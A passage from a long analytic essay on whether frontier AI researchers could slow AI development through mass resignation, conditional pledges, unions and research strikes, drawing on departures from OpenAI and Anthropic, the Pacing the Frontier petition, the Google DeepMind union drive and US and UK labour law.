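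The next table applies the third test to 100 leavers. It uses the same three destinations as before, but different values of r.

| Where the leavers go | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few resume capabilities research | 82 | 62 | 32 | 2 |
| Over half resume it | 42 | 22 | −8 | −38 |
| Nearly all resume it and settle in quickly | 9 | −11 | −41 | −71 |

When r is 0.1, a walkout slows the field at least a little, wherever the departing researchers go. When r is 0.6, it slows the field only if most of them stay out of capabilities research, and when r is 0.9, it has almost no effect even if most of them do.

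The large negative numbers depend on the lab hiring new people. If it replaces the leavers with AI instead, the rival can use similar AI, so hiring the leavers adds much less to the rival's output. Suppose r is 0.9 and q, the leavers' productivity in their new jobs, falls to 0.1. If nine in ten of them resume capabilities research, the field loses the output of about one person instead of gaining that of 71, and the walkout would hardly affect anyone except the researchers who quit.

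A higher r also changes the second test. Suppose that r is 0.3 in the earlier example, where a walkout would cost the lab $40 billion and a pause $30 billion, and that the whole loss from a walkout comes from missing research. If r rises to 0.6, the walkout costs only about $23 billion, and managers should refuse to pause even if they are certain that everyone will leave. They should still accept a three-month delay costing $5 billion if they put the chance of a walkout above about 22 percent, so staff may have to ask for less as AI improves.

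Researchers may also have to make their demands soon. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Managers who believe that date may expect a walkout in December 2026 to hurt the lab for 15 months rather than permanently, which gives them a reason to draw out any negotiation. The target could easily slip, and 15 months is a long time to fall behind in AI, but managers' expectations affect their decision even if they turn out to be wrong.

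Researchers and managers both need a current estimate of r, which is getting harder to make. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) found that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how much of their AI research is done by AI. That would help, but it would not show how a lab would manage with fewer people. A lab worried about a walkout would also have a reason to make its research look more automated than it is.

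### Who is hardest to replace

As of late 2026, a lab would probably be hurt most by losing the people who choose its research directions and can tell a real improvement from a lucky result. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. In the Epoch test, agents were weak at much the same things. Engineers who write the most difficult code for running models across thousands of chips would also be hard to replace, given how often OpenAI's agents failed at inference work.

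Researchers who mainly monitor training runs or run experiments that others designed have less power, because agents can already do much of that work. Many junior staff are in this position. Losing many of them would still hurt a lab, since somebody has to supervise the agents, but its remaining staff could cover for them more easily than for a research lead.

The best researchers may be directing many agents. Udinmwen reports that some spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents, which would be nearly $6 million over a year of 250 working days. When such a person leaves, the lab keeps the budget and the agents but needs someone who knows how to use them.

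Capabilities research could continue for some time without safety specialists, so their departure may do little to slow the next model. It could do more harm to a lab that has promised to test its models before release, or whose customers care about its reputation for caution. To threaten the research itself, safety specialists would need research leads and systems engineers to join them. Some research leads are also senior managers, so they would receive the letter rather than sign it.

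## Where leavers go, and whether they speed up less careful developers

A researcher who resigns because her lab is careless could slow the lab down and still make AI more dangerous. The formula for net slowdown does not count that harm. Whether her resignation helps also depends on where she goes, who replaces her and how other labs respond.

### How resigning could backfire or help

The most obvious danger is that a researcher who resigns takes what she knows, including which methods failed, to a rival. If the rival is less careful than the lab she left, she has made the problem worse.

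She could instead found a company. Even if it were more careful than any existing lab, it might still do harm, because the other labs might test their models less thoroughly to stay ahead of a new competitor.

When a researcher resigns, her lab will probably fill the job. If the replacement is as productive but less worried, the lab works at the same speed with less care. Even if the job stays empty, the lab has one fewer critic, and these losses add up. Suppose a petition for a pause would succeed if 300 of a lab's 1,000 researchers signed it, and 350 would sign. The petition still succeeds if 50 of them resign first, but it fails if 51 do, although any one of those resignations alone would have made no difference. If only 200 would have signed, their resignations don't affect the outcome, because the petition would have failed anyway.

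Resigning can also make AI safer. The researcher's old lab may slow down while it looks for a replacement. The researcher may help a more careful lab keep up with its rivals, or warn the public more freely than an employee could. Anthropic's founders did several of these things, which is why people cite the company as evidence both for and against leaving.

### The founding of Anthropic

On December 29, 2020, OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. He had helped build GPT-3, which the company considered the most powerful language model to date. OpenAI (2020) wrote that he and "a handful" of colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research.

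Commenters on *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, a LessWrong discussion, tracked other departures. Jack Clark, the policy director, and Chris Olah, who studied how models work internally, announced they were leaving, and Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan and Ben Mann also left. Amodei's sister Daniela apparently left in December, Nicholas Joseph in January and Amanda Askell in February. All of them joined the new company, Anthropic. Two other people in the discussion, Paul Christiano, who led alignment research, and Jacob Jackson, who had his own project, did not. By the time of Anthropic's first funding round, the Amodeis and at least nine other OpenAI employees had moved there, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*.

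The founders' safety concerns were partly about whom to trust. The Decoder reported that Amodei said he left OpenAI because he no longer believed its leaders were sincere, not because of technical disagreements. He had led the GPT-3 project, but other people made the key decisions about governance, safety studies and releases. In Hirschman's terms, he had given up on voice. In June 2026 he asked why anyone would argue with people whose vision they didn't share and whom they didn't trust (Business Today, 2026).

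A Wall Street Journal investigation that To Vima republished in 2026 also describes quarrels over power and credit. Amodei was angry when Altman and Brockman left him out of a meeting with Barack Obama, and he fought to keep Brockman away from the language models. He had already bargained over leaving in 2018, when he agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. He then learned that Altman had told those two they could fire him. In late 2020 Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei said that to stay he would have to report directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman.

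According to the published accounts, Amodei was asking for authority rather than a slowdown. So we can learn little from the founding of Anthropic about whether a threat to quit can win a pause, but a lot about what can happen after people leave. In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo contrasting companies that improve the world by selling products with companies that work for the public good by researching AI's dangers and opportunities. He thought the ideal mix was 75 percent public good and 25 percent market.

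Anthropic raised its first $124 million in May 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long funded work on AI risk, led the round. Other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Anthropic (2021) planned to spend the money on computationally intensive research into making large AI systems steerable, interpretable and robust, and expected to focus on research "in the immediate term". Its early work included studying how small language models compute their answers and training assistants with human feedback.

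Anthropic reported having about 40 employees when it announced its second funding round in 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed later that year, led the round. By the third round, in 2023, Anthropic was promising improvements to its chat products and to the interface through which other companies use its models. It had gone from a research group to a commercial competitor in about two years. Several of its first investors shared its concern about AI risk, which probably made this change easier.

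### Did Anthropic intensify the race?

OpenAI employed the people who had built GPT-3 until some of them left to found Anthropic. The two companies then had to worry about competition from each other. By June 2026, Anthropic's valuation was almost $1 trillion, according to Fortune (2026).

Coxon has made the most specific accusation. In a Q&A on X a week after he resigned, he said Anthropic had largely started the recent race towards recursive self-improvement because its leaders believed the race was inevitable. He added that OpenAI had to drop projects such as Sora, its video generator, because Anthropic was pushing so hard, 凤凰网科技 reported.

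He was well placed to compare the two labs, having worked at both within the year, though he had spent only months at Anthropic and was leaving in protest. OpenAI did close its Sora app to free up resources, and SmarterX, an AI education company, linked the closure to the rivalry. That supports the claim that Anthropic changed OpenAI's priorities. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic started the race, because OpenAI had already announced in October 2025 that it aimed to build an automated AI researcher. Anthropic may have sped up OpenAI's work towards a goal it already had.

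Anthropic had an early version of its model, Claude, in 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, four months after ChatGPT, so it did not start the earlier chatbot race by releasing first. The prospect of a competitor may still have hurried OpenAI. Google had the people and money to compete whether or not Anthropic existed, so Anthropic's effect on the pace of the field was probably small at first. It was probably much larger once Anthropic became one of the three leading labs.

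Competition has changed Anthropic too. In 2023 it promised to pause training if the risks became too high. Since February 2026 it has promised to delay development only if it is in the lead and the risk of catastrophe is significant, according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic研究员辞职 批评AI安全竞赛 两家公司均未负责任行事* (2026). That same month Amodei acknowledged that the company struggled to balance safety with commercial pressure (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*). A researcher who joined because of the original promise may now work for a less careful company without having changed jobs.

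### Did Anthropic make other labs more careful?

Anthropic's leaders argue that staying out of the race would be worse. Amodei recently told CNN that if the company developed AI too slowly, the wrong people would control the technology, which would also make a disaster more likely. A careful lab at the frontier can study the most capable models and press its rivals to match its precautions.

Anthropic has introduced several precautions that other developers could copy. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* credits it with driving much of the industry's safety practice through its detailed reports on new models, its Responsible Scaling Policy and Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles. Amodei explained in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*) that under the scaling policy, Anthropic tests each new model for dangerous abilities,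 such as helping someone build a biological weapon or doing AI research by itself. If the model passes a threshold, the company must apply corresponding security and safety measures. He said the policy was designed this way because people stop listening if a company imposes heavy restrictions on models that are plainly harmless.

Anthropic published the policy in September 2023. OpenAI published a framework with a similar structure that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The order is consistent with copying, but Dubach cautions in *Two Anthropics* that large labs facing the same regulatory pressure may have arrived at similar policies separately. Three months is also a short time for OpenAI to have written such a framework from scratch. By Amodei's account, some rivals do seem to have copied Anthropic in other ways after his new hires told those companies why they had turned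 them down.

Dubach sees a tension in Anthropic's strategy. To improve its rivals' behavior, Anthropic has to stay competitive in building the technology it calls dangerous, and the faster it scales, the more its case depends on rivals copying its safety practices. He thinks they have less reason to do so once Anthropic competes with them for revenue and contracts. I doubt this is true in general, since a rival losing customers to a more trusted company has good reason to copy whatever earned the trust. But it would not have that reason to copy precautions customers never notice, such as a delay in training.

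The founders also brought a habit of caution. Clark had managed OpenAI's 2019 decision to release GPT-2 in stages because of possible misuse. The industry then largely stopped withholding models and relied on safeguards instead. But in 2026 Anthropic initially restricted Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit serious software vulnerabilities, to organizations that would use it for defense.

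Anthropic probably sped up AI development and also spread some useful safety practices. There is decent evidence for each effect but hardly any showing which is larger. Much depends on whether safety research catches up in time, and so far it has not. The day after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

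### OpenAI's safety researchers in 2024

Jan Leike joined OpenAI soon after Amodei's group left, and took charge of alignment research. In 2023 he and Sutskever set up the Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted in DailyAI's *OpenAI’s leadership is rocked by another set of high-profile exits*. He soon joined Anthropic.

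The Decoder, citing Vox, reported that Cullen O'Keefe, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders also resigned, and that OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks. Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of AI had left over the several months to August.

OpenAI did not replace its alignment leaders with people who obviously cared less. Leike succeeded Christiano and the Anthropic founders, then left for Anthropic himself. Schulman took over from Leike and moved to Anthropic three months later, partly to focus on alignment. *John Schulman leaves OpenAI for Anthropic* records that he left Anthropic for Thinking Machines within about six months.

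The loss of critics looks more serious. In November 2023 Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, named Sutskever and Leike as the people, apart from Altman and other board members, whose departure would most reduce his confidence that OpenAI would handle AGI responsibly (Zvi, *OpenAI: Exodus*). Six months later both had left. In October 2024 OpenAI also disbanded its AGI readiness team when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. But people may have left because the company had already stopped listening to them, in which case they would have had little influence if they had stayed. OpenAI kept releasing models at a similar pace, so it is unclear from the releases whether losing these people made it faster or less careful.

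Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. This avoids one way of provoking a race, because rivals have no product launches to respond to. But the company is still trying to build superintelligence, investors valued it at $32 billion by April 2025, and it competes with other labs for chips and researchers. There is little sign that it has made OpenAI or Google move faster.

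But its founders could not control where their colleagues went next. Meta's recruits in 2025 included Gross and two Anthropic researchers. Less careful labs may later recruit people who trained at more careful ones.

### People who left frontier labs altogether

Christiano founded a non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, and later joined the US government's AI Safety Institute. Kokotajlo started a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, O'Keefe went to an institute for AI law, and Brundage set up a non-profit to promote independent audits of AI companies. Coxon said he was leaving the industry. None of them took frontier research to a competitor.

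Researchers who left could still influence the labs. Amodei named Christiano and METR as collaborators on the Responsible Scaling Policy, so outsiders helped create a practice that people cite in Anthropic's favor. Warning the public was harder for some of the people who left OpenAI in 2024, because under their exit agreements they could lose shares if they criticized the company. OpenAI said it had not cancelled anyone's shares for refusing to sign.

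No usable dataset of safety-related departures seems to exist. The next table is based on a hand count of the 19 best-known departures whose first destination is clear. It includes the ten named founders and early employees of Anthropic, and it counts Coxon twice because he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in 2026 for its greater concern about safety.

| First destination | Departures | Who |
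|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13 | Ten people in 2020–21, then Leike, Schulman and Coxon |
| Safe Superintelligence | 1 | Sutskever |
| Non-profits | 4 | Christiano, Kokotajlo, O'Keefe and Brundage |
| Out of the AI industry | 1 | Coxon |

In 14 of the 19 cases, the person went to a company that was building frontier models or intended to. But ten of those 14 people moved as one group, and of the other nine leavers, five went to non-profits or left AI. The count leans heavily towards OpenAI and people famous enough to make the news. Someone who quietly took a job at a less careful lab, or who told nobody that safety was the reason for leaving, would not appear in it.

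### The argument over quitting

*Do you work at an AI lab?*, a LessWrong post subtitled "Please quit", urges researchers to resign the same day and includes a resignation letter to copy. It describes the labs' hopes for AI as wishful thinking and warns readers that their consciences will not forgive them if they stay.

One commenter, who put the chance that AI kills everyone at over 50 percent, still advised staying in the lab until many workers tried to persuade their bosses to pause. The commenter argued that a replacement would probably be almost as good at capabilities research but care far less about the danger. The post's author answered that the time for a pause was now.

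If the replacement is almost as productive, whether the worried researcher stays or resigns barely changes the lab's speed. The commenter's case therefore depends on how much the researcher's concern affects what the lab does. That effect may be very small in an ordinary month for someone who runs experiments that others chose, but it could be large for someone who decides whether a model is safe to release.

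The assumption that a replacement will care less is also more accurate for some labs than others. In his resignation thread, Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake, but that people at Anthropic understood it well. Anthropic also attracts new staff who worry about AI. Joe Carlsmith, for example, left Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, in 2025 to help design Claude's character. Someone who resigns from Anthropic may have a successor with similar fears, though Amodei reportedly had doubts about some newer employees.

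The commenter's prediction about a later push for a pause has partly come true. The people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* could do so as employees only because they had stayed. But they did not threaten to quit, and most of their colleagues did not sign. Leike's experience is less encouraging. He spent three years at OpenAI, led a team working on the problem, and left saying that the company had put products first.

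Another argument concerns complicity. The post's author considered it immoral to advance AI capabilities at all, whatever anyone else did. Coxon similarly said that if the race was inevitable, one should not take part in it, and he criticized Anthropic's leaders for justifying their participation by its consequences. For someone who thinks this way, the prospect of a worse replacement is not a reason to stay. Past departures can show what might be lost by acting on this view, but they can't settle whether it is right.

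One commenter objected to the post's claim that researchers already knew they should quit and were deceiving themselves. He or she compared it to telling a Christian that they secretly know their religion is false, which is irritating and often mistaken. Hubinger's case supports the objection. He publicly put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent and kept working at Anthropic, so he is evidently not hiding the danger from himself, even if he is wrong to stay.

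### When a resignation speeds up a less careful developer

A researcher who changes jobs speeds up a less careful developer only if she continues capabilities research, joins an employer less careful than her last, and brings something it could not soon have obtained anyway. None of the 19 departures clearly meets all three conditions. People who leave over safety concerns usually choose somewhere they consider safer, although some, like Schulman, later move again.

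A researcher who leaves to found a competitor speeds up a less careful developer if her company is strong enough to make its rivals hurry and at least one of those rivals is less careful. Anthropic probably meets both conditions, since it became a serious rival to a company its founders did not trust. Safe Superintelligence is not clearly strong enough yet to make its rivals hurry.

A resignation can also make the old lab less careful, but only if the remaining staff or the replacement approves something that the person who left would have stopped or delayed. This may have happened at OpenAI after May 2024, but nobody outside the company can point to a decision that Leike or Sutskever would clearly have prevented.

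These people mostly left alone or in small groups and had time to choose where to go next. If two hundred researchers walked out together, many would need a salary, and some would need a visa sponsor within 60 days. The most careful labs might not have enough jobs for all of them, so a mass walkout could easily send more people to less careful developers than the earlier departures did.

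## Acting together: pledges, unions and research strikes

A mass-resignation threat needs hundreds of people to act together, and each of them may be waiting to see what the others do. A walkout may therefore never happen, even at a lab where many people would resign if enough of their colleagues did.

### Why willing people stay put

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave each member of a group a threshold, meaning the number of others who must act before that person will. Someone with a threshold of 0 will act alone, and someone with a threshold of 99 will act only after 99 others have.

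Suppose 100 workers at a lab are considering a walkout. Each has a threshold, the number of colleagues who must leave before they will, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99 with one worker at each number. The worker with threshold 0 leaves first, which is enough for the worker with threshold 1 to follow. Those two departures are enough for the worker with threshold 2, and the walkout spreads one person at a time until all 100 have left.

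Now suppose the worker with threshold 1 is slightly more nervous and has a threshold of 2 instead. The first worker still leaves, but two workers now need a second departure before they follow, and everyone else needs more than two, so the other 99 stay.

The two groups are almost equally willing to act, but an outsider would conclude that the first lab was in revolt and the second had only one dissenter. So neither managers nor the colleagues who might organize a walkout can infer from a single resignation that nobody else would leave.

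Early resignations do extra damage in this model because the people with the lowest thresholds are the most likely to have quit already, which may leave nobody willing to start a mass resignation. An early resignation might itself count as a start, but only if it is loud and public.

People have high thresholds for different reasons. Some fear punishment, which is easier to bear when many others share it. Some think a small walkout would achieve nothing, like the Anthropic employee who would probably quit if large fractions of the staff at other labs felt the same way. Others don't know what their colleagues think. The model fits all of these people, but it doesn't fit someone who would prefer that her colleagues take the risk. If 300 of them walk out and the lab pauses, she gets the pause and keeps her shares, so a larger walkout may make her less likely to join.

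### What a conditional pledge solves

A conditional pledge binds only once a stated number of people have signed it, so nobody has to go first. Suppose the second group of workers, in which only one person walked out, were offered a pledge that takes effect at 50 signatures. Every worker with a threshold of 49 or less could safely sign, because at least 49 others would leave with her. There are exactly 50 such workers, so the pledge would take effect and they would all leave. The worker with threshold 50 would then follow, and so would everyone after her, making a walkout of 100 instead of one.

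The example is fragile, though, because the pledge stalls at 49 if one of those 50 people never hears about it. Organizers also can't see anyone's threshold, so they have to guess how many signatures the pledge should require to take effect. If they set the number too low, cautious people won't sign because they could end up in a small group. If they set it too high, nobody will expect the pledge to take effect.

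Signatories can also break their promise to resign. Suppose the pledge reaches 50 signatories and the worker with threshold 20 then backs out. The worker with threshold 49 now has only 48 companions and drops out, which leaves the worker with threshold 48 one companion short, and so on until only 20 people are left. A pledge therefore needs either a penalty for backing out that is larger than the gain, which Schelling said any commitment needs, or enough signatories who would go ahead even if some others didn't.

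A pledge to resign doesn't settle where researchers go afterwards unless it covers that too. The number of signatories also doesn't show how much harder some are to replace than others.

### A pledge across seven labs

*Could frontier AI researchers collectively slow the race*, the LessWrong proposal from May 2026, applies the idea to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Each signatory would promise to stop advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees at each lab signed. The author did not specify K or N.

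Signatories could take part without resigning, by taking a holiday, a sabbatical or unpaid leave, walking out against company policy, or coming to work and refusing to do anything except safety research. They would demand nothing from their employers, so managers could not prevent the stoppage by making a concession. The author wants instead to slow the race for a while and push governments to act. The stoppage would be a stronger threat if it came with a demand, such as outside testing of the next model by a certain date.

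The author wants to begin with a survey asking lab employees whether they would publicly sign any version of the pledge and, if not, what was stopping them. Unlike earlier surveys, which asked researchers what they feared, it would ask what they would do about it. Because answering could put people's jobs at risk, the survey would probably need approval from a research ethics board, and therefore a university or similar partner.

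If enough people were interested, someone would build a secure website. Signatories would give their real names and prove where they worked, but the site would keep the names secret until the pledge took effect. Until then it would publish only a running count for each lab, without naming the lab, such as 27 at organization A and 98 at organization B. People could see how close the pledge was to taking effect and make plans. The author thinks the counts would be useful even if the pledge never took effect, because a promise to make a sacrifice is better evidence of researchers' fears than an ordinary open letter. That is true of high counts, but if a count stayed at 12 for a year, managers would conclude that they had little to worry about.

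Checking identities is the hardest practical problem. The site must confirm that a signatory works at a lab without alerting the lab, and the author doubts there is a risk-free way to verify a work email address. A leak would expose signatories before enough others had joined to protect them, which is the risk a conditional pledge is meant to avoid.

Signatories would also need a way to withdraw, particularly if they changed jobs. But nervous signatories could see from the public count when the trigger was close, and if several withdrew just before it was reached, the pledge might never take effect.

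The author lists several barriers to signing. Signatories could lose their jobs, damage their careers and reputations, or run out of savings, and some depend on an employer for a visa. Researchers in China could also face government scrutiny. Some people think their own work is harmless or that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, and others doubt that a pledge would change anything. A conditional pledge helps most with that last doubt. It helps people without savings only a little, and it doesn't give people who think their work is harmless a reason to sign.

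Requiring every lab to take part would make a stoppage more effective, but also much less likely to happen. If each of the seven labs had an independent 80 percent chance of reaching N, the chance that all seven would reach it would be only 21 percent. The labs' chances are probably correlated, which improves the odds, but a single reluctant lab could still block the stoppage.

One commenter argued that leaving any lab out would be risky. The leading model then scored 160 on a capability index, compared with 155 for Meta's best model and 154 for xAI's, and the leaders were gaining about 13.6 points a year. The commenter estimated that the labs he or she distrusted were two to five months behind, so a year-long halt at the leading labs would let them take the lead unless xAI's staff took part. The author replied that Meta and xAI were already on the list, and agreed that the second tier was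 close behind. The author also accepted that researchers might be running out of time to have a major effect.

The reply is fair, but the difficulty then becomes finding N people at xAI who are willing to sign. It also doesn't address capable labs outside the seven. A stoppage of two or three months would be safer on the commenter's figures, because other labs would have less time to catch up.

### Pacing the Frontier

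Two months later, lab employees did act together across companies, but to make a much easier request. *Pacing the Frontier*, which they signed and published on July 28, 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI does the research. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories: "they don't want a pause".

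A copy of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that akrolsmir saved on the first day has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. According to thezvi, there were 1,224 a day later. Almost a quarter of the first-day signatories withheld their names, even though OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition. Some may only have wanted to avoid attention online, but their anonymity doesn't suggest that people would readily put their names to a threat against their employer.

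The estimates of participation by company come from Andrew Trask, who searched the public list for each company's name and divided the results by LinkedIn headcounts:

| Company | Signatures | Headcount on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These figures are rough because LinkedIn headcounts depend on what people put in their profiles. The headcounts also include sales staff and recruiters as well as researchers, as does the list of signatories. The share among researchers could be much higher, but nobody can calculate it from this list because many signatories gave no job title.

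Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta account for 1,116 of the 1,134 signatures on akrolsmir's copy of the petition, which leaves 18 for the rest of the industry. If the seven-lab pledge had required even 20 people from each lab and attracted only the petition's signers, it would have failed at xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Chinese researchers had little reason to sign a request to the American government, but the shortage at xAI is harder to explain.

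Signing was a mild form of what Hirschman called voice. The signatories addressed a government rather than their managers, set no deadline, and did not say that they would resign, or do anything else, if Washington ignored them. Many of their managers agreed with them. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, Axios reported. A chief executive could learn from the list which employees were worried, but not which of them would quit.

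The organizers also chose words that people with very different views could accept. thezvi praised them for asking only for preparation and for avoiding the word "pause". Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought they were still playing down the danger. Both may be right. Careful wording brings in more signatures but makes each one less informative, so 1,224 signatures don't mean that 1,224 people are close to a walkout.

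The petition could still make a later threat easier to organize. An employee at Anthropic who thought she was nearly alone now knows of more than 500 colleagues who share some of her concern. If her threshold was high only because she didn't know what the others thought, it has probably fallen.

### The union at Google DeepMind

Staff at Google DeepMind in London have gone furthest towards a permanent organization. Their campaign grew out of anger over military contracts, not the pace of AI development. In early May 2026, DeepMind members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) voted by 98 percent to seek recognition, which would oblige Google to bargain with the union. Only existing members could vote, although the union would represent about 1,000 DeepMind staff (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). Union members can be expected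 to favor recognition, so the result is little evidence of what other staff want.

The members wanted Google to stop supplying AI to the US Defense Department and the Israeli military, and to restore its promise, dropped in 2025, not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. They also asked for an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds. The right to refuse matters most for a pause, because a researcher who had it in her contract could refuse to work on a training run she thought reckless, if the clause were broad enough.

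*Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* describes an earlier campaign by the CWU and a second union, Unite, which covered Google's British staff more widely. It grew out of the layoffs of 2023 and complaints about pay and discipline. Ethical concerns seem to have brought in people whom those issues had not. In *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026), the CWU attributed its drive at DeepMind to concern over the abandoned promise and reported that unprecedented numbers of staff had joined.

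Google refused to recognize the unions voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, a state-backed conciliation service. It described the unions' request as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday", according to Muvija M (2026), in *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*. The offer opened a period of 20 working days for talks, which the two sides could extend. If the talks failed, the unions could ask the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that decides such disputes, to force recognition.

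As of December 1, DeepMind still had no recognized union, but a vote of all its roughly 1,200 London staff was approaching. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reported that the union will win if more people vote yes than no, though organizers hope that more than half the office will take part. In November, Google also agreed to let a third union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices, after a change in the law gave unions a right to enter workplaces (Stan, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, 2026). The agreement does not include recognition of Prospect.

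Google now argues that staff can negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays, not over which contracts it signs. This is close to right about what the law can force Google to negotiate, because a compulsory recognition order covers only those three subjects unless both sides agree to add others. Even if the union wins the vote, it could still be unable to make Google discuss a right to refuse, let alone a pause.

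Winning recognition would help less directly. Union members vote on a strike by secret ballot, which works much like a conditional pledge because each member can vote yes knowing that nobody will walk out unless a majority agrees. The union counts the votes. A recognized union would also make it easier to reach the rest of the staff before such a vote.

Unionizing might spread to American labs. A DeepMind employee and organizer told Steinhorn that staff at these labs worry more about AI's risk to humanity than about military contracts, and that this could be enough to start unions there. The organizer thought Anthropic's staff were unusually devoted to Amodei but said that some were coming round to organizing. These are one person's impressions, and they may be optimistic because organizers tend to be hopeful.

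### Research strikes

DeepMind's union members have also considered research strikes. In one version, which Lovely quotes from the Guardian, staff would avoid work likely to significantly improve core products such as Gemini, but continue making minor updates to escape detection.

Researchers can strike secretly by withholding good ideas. Most experiments fail anyway, so a manager can't easily tell a researcher who is doing this from one who hasn't had any good ideas. But secrecy takes away much of the strike's bargaining power. Managers can't respond to a strike they don't know about, and if the union announces one without naming the strikers, managers can't tell whether 20 people or 400 are taking part. Colleagues can't tell either, so those with higher thresholds, in Granovetter's terms, never see that enough others have joined for them to join too.

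An open strike solves that problem but needs a demand the lab can meet, such as outside testing or a three-month delay. Researchers who refuse to return to capabilities work until AI is safe might wait many years, and their managers would reasonably treat them as people asking for a different job.

Liguori, a research engineer who helped with the union drive before resigning from DeepMind in October 2026, told Steinhorn that the labs "cannot afford strikes" because their systems need constant maintenance, but added that she was not saying a strike was close. Maintenance is probably not where labs are vulnerable, since agents already monitor training runs well. A strike by the people who choose research directions would take longer to notice, and their work would be harder to cover.

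### What American law protects

The US National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects workers who act together for "mutual aid or protection", even if they have no union. In 1962 the Supreme Court sided with seven machinists whose employer had fired them for walking out of a freezing workshop. The protection is strongest when workers object to their own pay or conditions, as those machinists did.

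The National Labor Relations Act may not protect researchers who walk out over a dangerous model, because they would be objecting to what the lab makes. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board ruled that the act did not protect nursing home employees who had reported excessive heat to a state hotline, because their concern was for the residents and not for their own working conditions. A lab could make the same argument about staff who fear for the public. The researchers might answer that a catastrophe would kill them too, but they would face that risk as members of the public, not as employees. They would have a stronger case if they demanded changes to their own jobs, such as a right to refuse certain tasks or protection for people who report problems.

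A separate 1947 provision covers workers who stop work because of "abnormally dangerous conditions" at their workplace. It fits existing physical hazards, such as those in mines, better than researchers' fears about a model their lab has not yet trained.

Under American law, an employer can't fire people for an ordinary strike over pay or conditions, but it can hire permanent replacements and take the strikers back only as vacancies open up. Research strikes are riskier, because the law does not generally protect employees who stay on the payroll and choose which parts of the job to do. A researcher who quietly stopped improving the model could be fired, while colleagues who openly walked out might have some protection.

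The act also excludes supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgment to hire, discipline, assign work to or direct other employees. The exclusion depends on duties rather than job title, so a "member of technical staff" who assigns tasks to six people may be a supervisor, while a "research lead" with no say over anyone's work may be an ordinary employee. Directing AI agents should not make someone a supervisor, since the agents are not employees.

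Courts also exclude managerial employees, who make or carry out the employer's policy, from labor-law protection. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that Yeshiva University's professors were managers because together they effectively decided what it taught and how. A lab might argue the same about senior researchers who decide what it builds. The people whose absence would hurt a lab most are therefore among the most likely to have no protection if they strike.

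### What British law protects

Britain has no general right to strike, but the law protects unions and their members from being sued or dismissed if the union has balloted its members and has a "trade dispute" with their employer. The dispute must mainly concern matters such as terms of employment, working conditions or the allocation of duties. A strike against a military contract, or for a pause in AI development, doesn't obviously qualify.

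The closest precedent is from 1977, when broadcasting staff threatened to block the BBC's transmission of the FA Cup final to South Africa in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal ruled that this was not a trade dispute. But Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested it might have become one if the staff had asked for a term in their contracts excusing them from such broadcasts and the BBC had refused. DeepMind's union members are asking for something very similar, a right of moral refusal.

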